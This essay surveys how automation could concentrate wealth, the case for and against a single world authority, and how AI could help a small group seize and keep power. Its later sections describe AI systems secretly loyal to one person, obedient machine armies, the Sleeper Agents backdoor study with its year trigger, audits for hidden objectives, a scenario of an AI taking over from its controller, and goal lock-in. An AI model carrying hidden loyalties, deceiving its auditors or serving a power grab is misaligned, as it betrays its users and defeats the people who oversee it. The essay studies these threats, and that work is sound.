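If wages stop mattering, income will depend on who owns the machines. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and many others own little except a house, which couldn't be used to make robots. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could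 settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In practice the rich save more and have access to better investments. Private companies, which small savers mostly cannot invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the heirs of those who were richest when automation arrived, or to the thriftiest among them. Poor countries would also lose their best route to growth, which has been importing equipment and employing underused workers.

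They propose a remedy from the economist Thomas Piketty, a high, progressive tax on capital coordinated across the world. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. They admit that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend on how much people saved.

Countries would need to coordinate their taxes on capital, because investors can move their money abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the investor would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after roughly a decade. At 100% a year, which is conceivable in an economy of self-copying factories, this would take less than a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful for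 anyone to punish.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates two claims: that labour's share will fall to zero, and that a global capital tax is then essentially the only way to limit inequality. Somebody could accept the first and reject the second. He lists several questions that the essay he discusses conflates, including how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The usual argument against taxing capital is that workers end up paying, because less investment means lower wages. That argument is much weaker when wages are a tiny part of income.

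In a January 2026 addition for economists, Trammell and Patel conceded that if output depends only on capital, a flat tax on spending, with the proceeds shared equally, would not discourage saving. Suppose the tax takes half of all spending. Someone who spends $100 now gets $50 worth of goods, and someone who first invests it at 10% gets $55 worth, so waiting still earns 10%. Such a tax could give everyone an income, but ownership of capital, and with it political influence, would still become more concentrated, so they prefer a tax that rises with wealth.

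The timing of the tax also matters. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, notes that under a standard theorem, the best tax on capital is zero before anyone has begun to save. After people have saved, a tax cannot discourage their past saving, so governments are strongly tempted to take their wealth. Real governments are always somewhere between these two situations, and investors who expect a large tax after automation may move their money beforehand.

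In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists in this debate often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false. Both sides need to assume that property is secure. The calculations about heirs and savers mean little if AI systems, or whoever controls them, can take what they want.

### Votes, advisers and shares

People without jobs would still have votes, and retired people are the best evidence that votes can be enough to protect them. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support older Americans, account for about a third of federal spending, and politicians are reluctant to cut them because older people vote. But workers pay for retired people's pensions and expect to need their own later. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population that had nothing else to bargain with.

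Trammell and Patel believe democracy could survive. They think redistribution would become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. They also think people can have real power because they are able to cause destruction, not only because they are necessary for production. They compare the problem to exercise, which people used to get at work and now get at the gym. But unlike people exercising at a gym, a population whose influence rests on its ability to do damage is a threat, which gives the government a strong reason to disarm and watch it.

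AI advisers could help people use the power they have. An adviser could read a long bill overnight, tell a voter what it would cost her and find thousands of others in the same position. This would partly address the worry that law and government will become too complicated to follow. Machines can do the work while people's values direct it, as in Carlsmith's example of the parent and the guard. But good advice is of limited use to people without leverage, such as those who have no legal rights or no court that will uphold them.

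Shares could replace wages for people who own enough of them. A household with $50,000 in an index fund that returns 5% receives $2,500 a year. To replace a salary of $60,000 a year, that income would have to grow 24-fold, which is possible if automation makes the economy grow enormously. The 42% of Americans who owned no shares in 2022 would get nothing this way, however large the growth. People in countries with little capital would be even worse off, since they can't vote in the countries where most of the machines are.

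Voters in rich democracies could change who owns what, and they are better able to do it now than they would be after full automation, because a general strike still costs employers a great deal and governments still need the taxes workers pay.

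## Would a single authority steer better than competition?

A high tax on capital drives investors to countries that don't charge it, and an agreement not to burn galaxies for fuel is useless if one settler ignores it. Both need someone who can enforce them everywhere, so some people conclude that the world needs a single authority, or at least that one responsible country should get far enough ahead to fill that role.

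### What a singleton could do

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton by its power to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government or a friendly superintelligent machine with these powers would qualify. Bostrom suggests that even a moral code could count if it required its followers to favour one another and it spread until everyone found it in their interest to join.

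Singletons can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives an example of how rivalry can push people into risks they would rather avoid. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. But suppose they had left a 1% chance of disaster, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would go ahead, so they might have tested the bomb anyway. An authority with no rivals could have finished the study before deciding whether to test.

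This argument makes three empirical assumptions: that rivals cannot make lasting agreements, that an authority would use its freedom to be careful, and that creating it would not start the war it is supposed to prevent. The evidence on the first is mixed. After decades of fearing nuclear war, the superpowers still had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, but the world's total has since fallen to roughly 12,000 without any world government. Nobody has tested the second. On the third, Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky while other countries are strong. He thinks one will probably form eventually, but doesn't claim it will be good.

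### One cheap weapon

Bostrom's other argument compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be un-invented. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

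Persuading people to be less violent would help little if a single attacker could do enough damage. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of potential attackers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because thousands would remain.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, states cannot reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

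Different dangers would require different kinds of control:

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A few people can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Constant surveillance in every country |
| States gain by striking first | Nuclear forces that an enemy could easily find and destroy | A global body able to disarm and inspect states |
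| Millions of people each do a little harm | Warming of 15 or 20°C | Limits that every country has to enforce |
| Nobody knows about the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

To show what constant surveillance might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and an officer looks at the video and decides whether to send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. But it would do little to prevent wars between states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at controlling their own populations.

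His argument supports giving authorities enough control to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, but not to run the rest of people's lives. Narrower measures would also give some protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that no one else would need a machine to make it.

Whether a black ball exists is an empirical question that Bostrom calls open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. There is better evidence that somebody would use one. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, sought nuclear and biological weapons, and so did al-Qaeda. The argument also assumes that weaker defences would fail, which is an empirical question too. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making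 the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Someone who wants to build such a system also has to believe that it would do less harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. That depends partly on values, and Bostrom says he offers no judgment on the overall balance.

### The case for a national project

Neither of Bostrom's papers recommends a particular holder of power, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) does. It argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in people taking his forecasts seriously.

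Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and to make a decade's progress in a year or less. A country only months ahead when this began could gain an overwhelming military advantage. He thinks AI companies guard their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that no start-up is fit to handle superintelligence. He therefore expects the US government to take charge through some kind of national project by about 2027 or 2028. A comfortable lead would also make the project safer, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous system, while one two months ahead would lose its lead by doing so.

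Most of the premises are empirical forecasts: that progress will accelerate this sharply, that a lead in AI will bring military dominance, and that China would race rather than accept a deal. The last depends partly on what the United States does. The premise that it would be better for democracies to win than for a dictatorship is a value judgment that most people in democracies would accept.

A national project could end the race among American companies but make the race with China worse. If China's leaders believe that coming second means permanent subjection, they have strong reasons to sabotage the project or attack before it succeeds. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which states gain by striking first.

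If the project succeeded, the US government would be close to a singleton. Aschenbrenner trusts American courts, elections and military law more than he trusts the head of a private company, and he notes that these institutions have lasted more than two centuries. The comparison is fair, since a chief executive faces fewer checks than a president. But presidents have so far needed many soldiers and officials, so the institutions' long record is weaker evidence about a president who needs very few.

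### No rival to correct a mistake

Bostrom himself gives much of the case against a singleton. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people may leave, foreign inventions may gradually reach it, and reformers can point to a more successful neighbour. Around three million East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many who stayed could watch West German television. People under a bad singleton would have no neighbouring state to escape to or learn from. Such a singleton might also be permanently stable if surveillance let it find every opponent early.

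A good singleton could reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. But a government that can defeat every threat to its supremacy can also defeat every reformer, and its rulers may not be able to tell reformers from threats.

Moral errors are a particular worry because the people who make them usually don't know it. A world authority founded in 1700 would very probably have permitted slavery. Carlsmith reminded Patel of Thomas Jefferson's remark that a civilisation should not have to keep its ancestors' customs any more than a man should have to wear the coat he wore as a boy. Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, and his principle would not have helped them if he had been able to make his generation's practices permanent. An authority could write elections and amendments into its constitution, but it would then have to let people who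 disagreed with it win.

Rulers can also be good at first and become harmful as conditions change. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which a country run by its main business owners can initially do better than a democracy. The owners are productive and pay low taxes, but they also make it hard for new firms to compete. As new opportunities arise and talent appears elsewhere, those barriers protect owners who are no longer the most capable, and the democracy overtakes their country. Under a singleton, there would be no separate democracy whose success could show what had gone wrong.

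### Could anyone be trusted with everything?

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* examines an argument implying that almost no choice of ruler would be good enough to avoid these problems. The argument starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. For example, an AI system that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever, and Yudkowsky would consider that future worthless.

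The reasoning relies on a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Two standards can rank ordinary cases similarly but extreme cases very differently. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is not the best player. A very powerful agent would search a vast range of possibilities for whatever scored highest by its own standard, and the result might be no better than a random one by a slightly different standard.

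Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to machines. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of bliss inside a simulation. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They might support many of the same charities today, but with absolute power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. The AI researcher Nate Soares predicts that early AI minds will be a tangle of conflicting drives and that where they end up will depend on how exactly they resolve them, which Carlsmith points out is a fair description of people too.

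If small differences in values ruin the future, nobody can trust anyone else with it. They can't trust themselves for long either, because a book or a love affair might change their values slightly. To show where these premises lead, Carlsmith follows them to the conclusion that only one person at one moment is fit to rule. He doesn't endorse that conclusion, and he says it isn't Yudkowsky's view.

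The conclusion is absurd enough to suggest that at least one premise is wrong. Value may be less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. The AI researcher Katja Grace compares his examples to leaving the nose off a face. That would look wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never make that mistake. Human values might also converge if people thought about them long enough, though Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. He believes that many people, given total power, would do far better than a system that only maximised paperclips.

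A reader of the essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values is bad for us, then so is population growth, since every new person has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. The reader doubts that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves. It does less to weaken the case against a single ruler, because new people live under the same laws as everyone else and can't overrule them. Carlsmith similarly concludes that the problem has more to do with the balance of power than with values.

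The fragility of values is not by itself a reason to divide power. Suppose a hundred groups each care only about the part of the universe they control. Equal shares would give each group 1% of what it wants, and a lottery to choose a dictator would give each a 1% chance of getting everything, which is the same on average. Division is better if the groups dislike gambling, or if a small share would nearly satisfy them. Carlsmith told Patel that space has enough resources to nearly satisfy a great many values. Division also helps only if some of the shares go to someone good. Carlsmith imagines a world that AI systems divide between staples and thumbtacks, which would have little value even though it has no dictator.

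### Stalin's fear of rival systems

In Patel's version of the critics' complaint, people who work on alignment ask only that AI not kill everyone, which is hard to oppose, but underneath they are pessimistic about where history goes when no one controls it. Patel's comparison with Stalin is about what happens when a ruler takes this pessimism seriously. The Bolsheviks feared rival systems, so they planned a worldwide revolution as well as attacking the kulaks at home.

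The comparison applies well to a singleton, because by definition it can prevent threats to its supremacy. If any rival might become a threat, the ruler has a reason to crush even those that are harmless today.

Carlsmith had already rejected the search for the right dictator, and self-defence was the only use of control he supported with confidence. But he also thinks distrust of control can go too far. In the last essay of his series, he gives smallpox and invading Nazi soldiers as examples of things people were right to fight. He also told Patel that a group building a weapon able to kill nearly everyone would justify drastic intervention, but warned that governments can use such dangers as an excuse to expand their power. His answer was to check in each case whether the risk is real.

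Limiting control to self-defence is sensible, but Stalin also claimed to be defending himself against saboteurs and foreign enemies. The limit protects people only if someone other than the ruler can check whether the threat exists. A national AI project would have trouble meeting that condition, because much of the evidence about a foreign rival's progress would be secret.

### What happens when a leader dies

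Economists have tried to measure how much difference individual rulers make. This is difficult because a bad economy can bring down a government, so a change in growth may cause a change of leader rather than result from it. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, they found 57 deaths they could use. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death, and tested whether the change was larger than the country's usual ups and downs.

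The variance of these changes was 31% higher than normal. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average leader with one who is better than about 84% of leaders (one standard deviation above average) adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. In autocracies the figure was 2.1 points, which would make a country about 50% richer after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. They found no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effects were strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to constrain the leader.

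China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. These are among the most dramatic cases, and the average change across all 57 deaths in the study was almost exactly zero. The study shows that unchecked leaders make a big difference to growth, for better or worse, but not that they are worse on average. Only 22 of the deaths were in democracies, so the study could have missed a smaller effect there.

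Rizio and Skali tested whether autocrats raise or lower growth, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. With so many autocrats, some will see a boom by luck. The number whose countries grew unusually fast was no higher than chance would produce, but the number whose countries grew unusually slowly was significantly higher. The successful autocrats had mostly inherited their growth. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, income per person fell by more than half under Mobutu Sese Seko, who acquired a fortune of about $5 billion.

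These results don't disprove the common view that Lee Kuan Yew made Singapore rich, but they suggest that a country which gives one person unchecked power shouldn't expect to get someone like him. The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings, whose work Rizio and Skali discuss, are more sceptical about leaders in general and conclude that they matter little for growth.

### Democracy and growth

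The columnist Thomas Friedman once argued that one-party rule by a "reasonably enlightened group" can impose necessary but unpopular policies. Four economists who had studied countries between 1960 and 2010 replied in ProMarket (2018). In the full paper, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues estimate that a country that becomes democratic is about 20% richer after some 30 years than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.6% a year.

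Countries may become democratic during an economic crisis, and the recovery afterwards could be mistaken for a benefit of democracy. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* quotes the economists describing how they used four years of GDP figures to estimate how likely each country was to become democratic, then in effect compared countries that did with countries that almost did. They also used regional waves of democratisation, which are less likely to result from one country's economic troubles. Both methods gave similar results. But Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) describes the academic evidence that democracy causes growth as weak at best, so the 20% figure is not a consensus.

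Official growth figures may also make autocracies look more successful than they are. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared the growth governments reported with the increase in night-time light satellites recorded. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more growth. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 3% might be reported as about 4%. If so, studies that rely on official figures probably underestimate the benefits of democracy. Misreporting is also a risk for a single authority, because a ruler whose officials are afraid to report bad news may not know how the country is doing.

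These studies are about national governments that exist alongside others, and they measure income rather than whether a society has good values. They also compare democracies with autocracies, so they can't settle whether there should be a world authority, which could itself be democratic. Some of the ways democracy seems to help may matter less under advanced AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that it increases investment and schooling, encourages reform, improves public services and reduces unrest. Schooling would do little for growth if machines did nearly all the work. Advanced AI might also give rulers better information, which would weaken Hayek's case against central planning.

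Jones and Olken's finding that rulers with few checks vary enormously is probably the one that transfers best. With nearly 200 countries, a few terrible rulers do limited damage to the world as a whole, and they eventually die. A singleton would be a single draw from the same wide range of outcomes, and if machines administered it or preserved its founder's wishes, death might not end a bad one.

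### Making society harder to damage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose trying to make AI safe by limiting who can build or obtain powerful systems, an approach they call nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly. They also argue that the limits would have to become stricter every year, because the knowledge needed to build such systems is already widespread and the cost of matching any given level of ability keeps falling. In their view, the limits would also leave the world dependent on a few companies or governments, so a single failure or theft could affect everyone.

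Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a society's ability to prevent harm at many points and recover from what it can't prevent. For example, an AI company can't stop every criminal from using AI to write convincing scam emails. But email providers can filter those emails and banks can delay suspicious payments, so protection doesn't depend on a single organisation getting everything right.

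This is a good answer to dangers that arrive gradually or in small pieces, since people can learn from the first attacks. It works less well against Bostrom's cheap atomic bomb, because a city can't filter out an explosion or recover from it quickly. The disagreement is largely empirical. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and defences that keep up, while Bostrom worries about an invention that gives attackers a lasting advantage. If AI systems sped up research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, society would have much less time to adapt, and relying on resilience alone would be riskier.

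### Too much control or too little

People who fear a black ball and people who fear tyranny could both be right. Suppose that without a world authority there is a 10% chance of devastation this century. An authority would cut this to 2% but have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two disasters are equally bad, the authority is worth having, because it reduces the total risk from 10% to 7%. If the tyranny would be twice as bad, its 5% chance counts as 10%, the weighted total becomes 12%, and the world is better off without the authority.

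Nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities. Tyranny may be worse than devastation, because a civilisation that lost 15% of its people could recover, while a stable singleton might never end. But devastation would be just as permanent if the black ball killed everyone.

Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. Bostrom thinks a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days, whereas a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. But it would still be tempting to use, and he quotes a warning that cameras in people's homes would be hard to remove and dangerous in the wrong hands, even if for many years the police had needed a warrant to turn them on.

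Authorities with narrow powers are a partial solution. International inspectors already check what many countries do with their uranium, without governing those countries, and a similar body could monitor the largest AI data centres or the companies that make DNA. Such a body would be far less dangerous than a world government if the wrong people controlled it. But it can guard only against dangers people have already thought of, and countries can refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea has done since 2009.

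## How could AI help a small group take power and keep it?

Anyone who wants to rule needs a great many other people to cooperate, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. This would also limit inspectors with narrow powers who tried to turn themselves into a world government. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, which might make power easier to seize and would probably make it much easier to keep.

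### When soldiers refuse

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken charge of the country. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded almost everyone in the country who carried a gun. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, stayed in the parliament building while a large crowd gathered outside, and a few tank crews came over to his side. The plotters planned to storm the building at night, but officers of the KGB's special forces and several army generals were unwilling to attack. On 21 August, after three people had died, the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow and the coup collapsed.

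The officers' motives are unclear, since everyone involved had reasons to sound principled afterwards. Some probably didn't want to kill civilians, and others may have thought the plotters would lose. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so in a coup they join whichever side they expect the rest to join. This is why plotters rush to control broadcasting. In Moscow, the state television news showed Yeltsin speaking from a tank, and any officer who watched it could see that the plotters weren't in control. If Singh is right, soldiers can abandon a ruler just because they doubt that others will obey, even if few of them have strong principles.

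A single refusal achieves little. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced him and sent the army in anyway, and in June its troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or end an occupation. They counted 53% of the mainly non-violent campaigns as successes, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that this is because far more people will join an unarmed movement than an armed one. A large crowd is likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police, which makes it harder for the police to shoot.

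Later research has weakened these findings. Movements may choose peaceful methods where the government is already shaky, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. The line between violent and non-violent campaigns is also blurry. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley's *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) found, in a study of 103 undemocratic countries, that riots were also associated with political liberalisation. Governments seem to have learned how to respond, too. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, although violent ones had done even worse.

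Chenoweth also popularized the rule of thumb that no government survives once 3.5% of the population actively takes part in a campaign against it. She later acknowledged exceptions, including Bahrain in 2011, where the monarchy outlasted protests well above that size. Bahrain recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help. The forces facing the crowd therefore had few relatives in it, which probably makes them the closest example in the data to a force of machines.

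### What a plotter would no longer need

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove a small group's need for others' cooperation. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The paper focuses on people who use AI to take power, including elected leaders who abolish the limits on their own office, rather than on AI systems that take power for themselves.

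The simplest possibility is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a leader. Suppose a government replaces many of its soldiers, police and officials with machines because they are cheaper or because a rival country has done so. Somebody has to decide whether the machines will obey the head of government when the orders are illegal. If they will, the leader no longer has to worry that the people carrying out orders will refuse, as happened to the Soviet plotters. The leader could set this up openly, because people tend to accept that an army should obey its commander. The machines wouldn't have to replace the whole army, either. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when everyone else stood aside, and according to Singh, soldiers are more likely to stand aside if they know that part of the force will certainly obey.

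Hidden loyalties would remove another check, inspection by the people who buy and regulate AI. A system could appear to serve its users while favouring one person, such as the head of the company that built it or an engineer with enough access to its training. Human conspirators may boast, quarrel or confess, but copies of a program would do so only if they were badly designed. Organisations that normally watch one another, such as the army, police and courts, might also buy the same system. If AI systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

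There is some evidence that a secret loyalty could be hidden in an AI model. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, later tested whether people could find a model's secret goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave such a model to four teams. Three found the goal. The fourth, which like most customers could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and real plotters would have to evade people who were looking for plots. The results therefore show only that inspection is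 difficult and depends heavily on access.

The last of the three dangers is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If one group had far better AI than anybody else, it could run a huge number of copies as strategists, hackers and weapons designers before outsiders knew what those copies could do. The group would have no rivals with similar abilities to keep it in check, and it would no longer need to recruit human experts who might object.

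A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in software on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners chosen by the company used it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious weaknesses, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model. Anthropic shared the model so that others could repair their software, but a company with worse intentions could have kept quiet and used the weaknesses to break into systems.

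These dangers would be worse in combination. A company's leaders might use exclusive access to plan, hidden loyalties to get inside an army, and obedient machines to rule afterwards. But each step could fail. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and *Here Are The Pathways*, an online post that finds the threat convincing, says there has been little empirical work on the threat.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who uses AI to take power from other people cannot easily use those same people to keep the AI under control. He would have to trust the AI completely, so a system with its own goals could take the country from him. This should deter a careful plotter, but it doesn't make anyone else safer if, as the commenter expects, such attempts make an AI takeover more likely.

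### Keeping power for a very long time

A dictator's successors often have different aims. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping abandoned most of Mao's economic policy within a few years of taking over. Even an institution that survives may change its aims. The Catholic Church has lasted almost 2,000 years, but it no longer teaches what it taught in the Middle Ages about lending at interest or religious freedom.

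In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that such an institution would be technically possible, and don't predict that anyone will build one.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store AI systems that understand and share the founders' goals, or, if the technology ever exists, detailed copies of the founders' minds. When a difficult case arose, it could start up an original copy and ask it what to do. A written constitution isn't enough, because words are vague and people argue about what the founders meant.

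Computers can store information almost perfectly. Suppose an institution keeps its goals in a single file that has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. The file would probably be corrupted within a century. If the institution instead keeps 15 copies in different places, compares them once a year and restores the version that most of them share, it loses the goals only if at least eight copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about six in ten trillion in any given year, or less than one in a million over a million years.

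The institution would also have to enforce its goals. Today this means repeatedly passing them on to new people. If each new ruler has a 90% chance of staying faithful to the founder, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 35%. AI systems don't age, so the institution could staff its police, courts and ministries with copies of a system it had already tested. The copies could check one another, and the institution could reset any that began to behave differently.

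Finally, the institution would have to survive shocks. It could keep copies and factories in many places so that a local earthquake or war would not destroy it, and it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a rebellion early. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with most of the world's economic and military power behind it, and that people can build AI systems that reliably do what their makers want. If both assumptions hold, the institution would face few of the ordinary causes of collapse.

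### What could still go wrong for it

Storing goals is easier than applying them. An AI system from 2040, restarted in the year 12,000, would have almost none of the background needed to settle a dispute. Somebody would have to teach it, and the teaching might change its judgments. The institution could teach several fresh copies separately and compare their answers, which would catch some errors but not a bias in what they were all taught. Applying simple goals, such as keeping one family in power, would be much easier than applying a goal like justice. So the technology would probably work best for rulers with simple goals they don't want to reconsider, which is a bad sign for the future it would preserve.

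The regime could also fail from within. The arithmetic about 15 copies assumes that errors are independent. If all the police and judges are copies of one system, they share its flaws, and a trick that fools one will fool them all. Using different systems would protect against this, but they are more likely to disagree about what the goals require. The founders might also fall out before they finish. They would be choosing whose wishes to make permanent, which gives each of them a strong reason to act against the others first.

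The assumption about outside rivals is the hardest to meet. A group that seized one country would still face others, some with nuclear weapons. It would have to conquer them, make a deal with them or outgrow them all, and a state that spends heavily on watching its own people may not grow fastest. Distance would make control harder in space, since the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away and a ruler would wait over eight years for a reply to an order sent there.

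Most of these objections are about whether a lock-in would last for millions of years, so they give little reason to doubt that a shorter one could happen. An institution whose goals drifted slowly over 5,000 years would not meet Finnveden and colleagues' standard for lock-in, but it would still be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under it. The case against a lock-in lasting a century or two depends mainly on whether one group could become dominant at all.

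### Who controls AI now

AI spending is already very concentrated. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or about $2 billion a day (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That was 77% more than in 2025, and much of the money is for AI data centres. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Amazon later raised their plans further.

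The largest AI data center in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its capacity was about 946 megawatts, roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average. It belongs to Elon Musk's AI business, so one man has a great deal of control over it. Other large sites involve several companies. Amazon built one in Indiana that Anthropic uses, and OpenAI relies on partners, including Oracle, for its site in Abilene, Texas. If a data center's owner can cut off the power, that gives some protection against a coup by the company using it, unless the owner is also involved.

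The leading AI model changes often. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Lower-ranked models had also been catching up with the leader. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* compared scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that the gap between the best and tenth-best models had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year.

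The figure of 17 makes the contest look a little more open than it is, because a new leading model can come from the company that already led. In Epoch AI's table, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026 and its successor GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, too close to OpenAI's best score to tell which model is better. Very few companies appear at the top.

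People outside those companies can download and run open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these had been four months behind the best closed models since January, or about 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If this also holds for the index, the lag is closer to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

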